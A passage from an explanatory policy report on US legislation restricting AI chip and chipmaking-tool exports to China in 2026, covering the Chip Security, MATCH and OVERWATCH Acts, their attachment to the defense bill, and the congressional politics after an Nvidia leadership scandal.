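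This may explain the different reports. If negotiators kept the structure and shortened the waiting period to 18 months, the ban would be permanent, but officials could loosen it after 18 months. Banks's July summary fits this less well, because it describes a prohibition that the bill "extends" for 18 months, which sounds like an expiry date. Congress may also have changed the provision between July and December. The difference matters because Congress would have to act to keep an expiring ban in place, whereas a permanent ban would continue unless officials agreed to loosen it.

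### The Chip Security and MATCH Acts

The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of revealing diversion, but it doesn't decide who may buy them. A version posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism, and suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow larger shipments to more countries. By June 2026, the text posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) required the mechanism to be technically feasible and cost-effective, and required the department to consult chipmakers and other experts first. These changes address the industry's complaint about untested technology, but they also give a reluctant department grounds for delay. Eastland reports that the negotiated version accepts either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

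The MATCH Act deals with the machines that make chips. Its House version, published by GovInfo, names Chinese toolmakers such as Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and calls for keeping American and allied technology from them. A related amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have agencies identify equipment that the United States controls and its allies do not. American officials would first negotiate with those allies, and if the talks did not close the gaps, the United States would impose its own controls on foreign companies.

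The act would therefore limit allied governments' discretion as well as the president's. Eastland reports that an earlier version would have banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the act would now require them to get American permission instead. This change affects ASML in particular.

The Remote Access Security Act has not become law, but negotiators have added limits on remote access to the OVERWATCH Act, using language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. If those limits become law, BIS's November rule on foreign data centers would no longer depend only on the bureau's disputed reading of its existing powers.

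### The votes in late 2026

All three main bills had strong support well before Nvidia's scandal. Senate leaders put them in a package of amendments to the defense bill in July, but Democrats then blocked debate on the bill over its cost and the war with Iran. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own defense bill by 219 to 206 on July 22. The House bill has no comparable chip limits.

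In September, Nvidia and AMD reportedly asked the administration to get the OVERWATCH provisions removed, arguing that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip development (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*). The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

Keeping chip limits out of the final bill became much harder in November. Jensen Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Schumer cited his return as a reason for Congress to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip limits to the bill, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. The scandal seems to have changed the leaders' willingness to defy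 Nvidia and the White House more than it changed the number of votes. Republican leaders also had reason to hurry because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the three bills. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that his was the last consent the negotiators needed. Shortly afterward, Scott opened the hearing at which Huang testified. Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight the GAIN AI Act, and Huang replied that he didn't know the bill's details. That day, the negotiators expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.

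Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign the defense bill because he wants the money, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. He has less reason to veto this one, since he has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. He is more likely to object to the provisions that would end H200 licenses his own administration granted.
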